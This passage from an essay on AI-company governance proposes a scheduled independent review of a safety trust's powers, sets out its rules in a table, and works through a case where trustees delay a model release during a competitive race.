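An expiring override also gives shareholders a reason to use it just before the deadline. Shareholders who are unsure whether the trustees are sensible can wait and see while the override lasts. In its last month, waiting means giving it up, so some will vote to remove the trustees as a precaution. Raising the threshold in several small steps makes each deadline less important. Anthropic's charter thresholds rose in one step in November 2025, and shareholders are not known to have tried to use their power beforehand. But they had little reason to,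 since the company's value was growing quickly and the trust had not visibly cost them anything.

### A workable review

A review can correct an old safeguard without putting it at risk every few years if the safeguard stays in force by default and an independent finding makes it easier to reform.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Every three years, and also when the founders' control ends or a guardian's seat has been empty for six months |
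| Reviewer | Three people with no recent financial tie to the company or its rivals, whom an independent enforcer appoints a year ahead |
| Evidence | The guardians' votes and minutes, their requests for information, the company's refusals, safety test results, and confidential interviews with employees |
| Published finding | Within six months, with reasons, any dissent, and replies from the guardians and the company |
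| Default | The safeguard continues unchanged if the reviewers are late, disagree, or recommend nothing |

At the recent rate of about one new version every three months, a leading model could go through about 12 versions between regular reviews. More frequent reviews would keep the reviewers better informed, but the guardians would be under review almost constantly. Having specific events trigger reviews is a reasonable compromise. A falling share price or a rival's launch should not trigger one, because the company's critics could then call a review whenever caution became expensive.

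The reviewers should examine decisions as well as procedures. They could ask which releases the trustees had considered delaying, whether they had decided against it because they were content or because they were afraid, and whether they had expected shareholders to retaliate. To answer those questions, the reviewers would need access to the minutes and the trustees.

The reviewers' finding should have consequences, so that renewal does not become routine. If they conclude that a term no longer serves the mission, shareholders could change it with two thirds of the votes instead of 85%. The founders' special share should not count, because it could supply most of those votes. A finding of misconduct by trustees should go to a court, which could replace the trustees without changing the powers of the role.

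The reviewers are the weak point of this design. Few people both understand advanced AI and have no ties to any company that makes it. The company would also be paying for the review, even if it had set the money aside years earlier. An enforcer too close to the trustees might appoint reviewers who would protect them.

### A review that falls due during a race

Suppose the reviewers start work on March 1. In February the trustees blocked a model's release for six months so it could be tested, and a rival plans to launch a similar model in June. The company's managers argue that the trust is no longer necessary.

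If the trust expired on September 1 unless shareholders renewed it, the managers would hardly need to argue, because founders with 50.1% of the vote could end it by doing nothing. The trustees would know this in March, and releasing the model would be the easiest way to save the trust. The review would then work as an override, even though no one had voted against the trustees.

Under the design in the table, the trustees keep their powers during the review. The finding is due by September 1, after the six-month block has ended, so a favorable finding cannot release that model early. Managers gain nothing by delaying the review, since a late finding leaves the trust in place. They might still withhold test data to influence the result, so the rules should bar any loosening based on a review in which the company withheld evidence. Trustees could also obstruct the review to avoid criticism,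 so the enforcer would need a right to ask a court for their records.

If the trustees are wrong and the model is harmless, the company may permanently lose customers while it waits for the finding. Shareholders could still try to win 85% of the votes without a finding, but otherwise they would have to bear the loss. A faster review would reduce that loss, but the reviewers would then be judging a dangerous model as quickly as the managers who wanted to release it.

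The race between AI labs might also lead reviewers to sincerely conclude that one company's caution no longer protects anyone, and they could be right. Appointing them a year earlier makes it harder for managers to choose people who already hold that view. Limiting each finding to particular terms also helps, because a weak case for blocking one model doesn't justify abolishing the trust.

OpenAI has no scheduled review of this kind, so the company can choose when to reopen its arrangement. Fried thinks it might do so if a public offering proved difficult, and told Fortune (2026) that "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants." The attorneys general would then receive the request when the company most needed money. Under a fixed timetable, they would at least examine the agreement in quieter years too.
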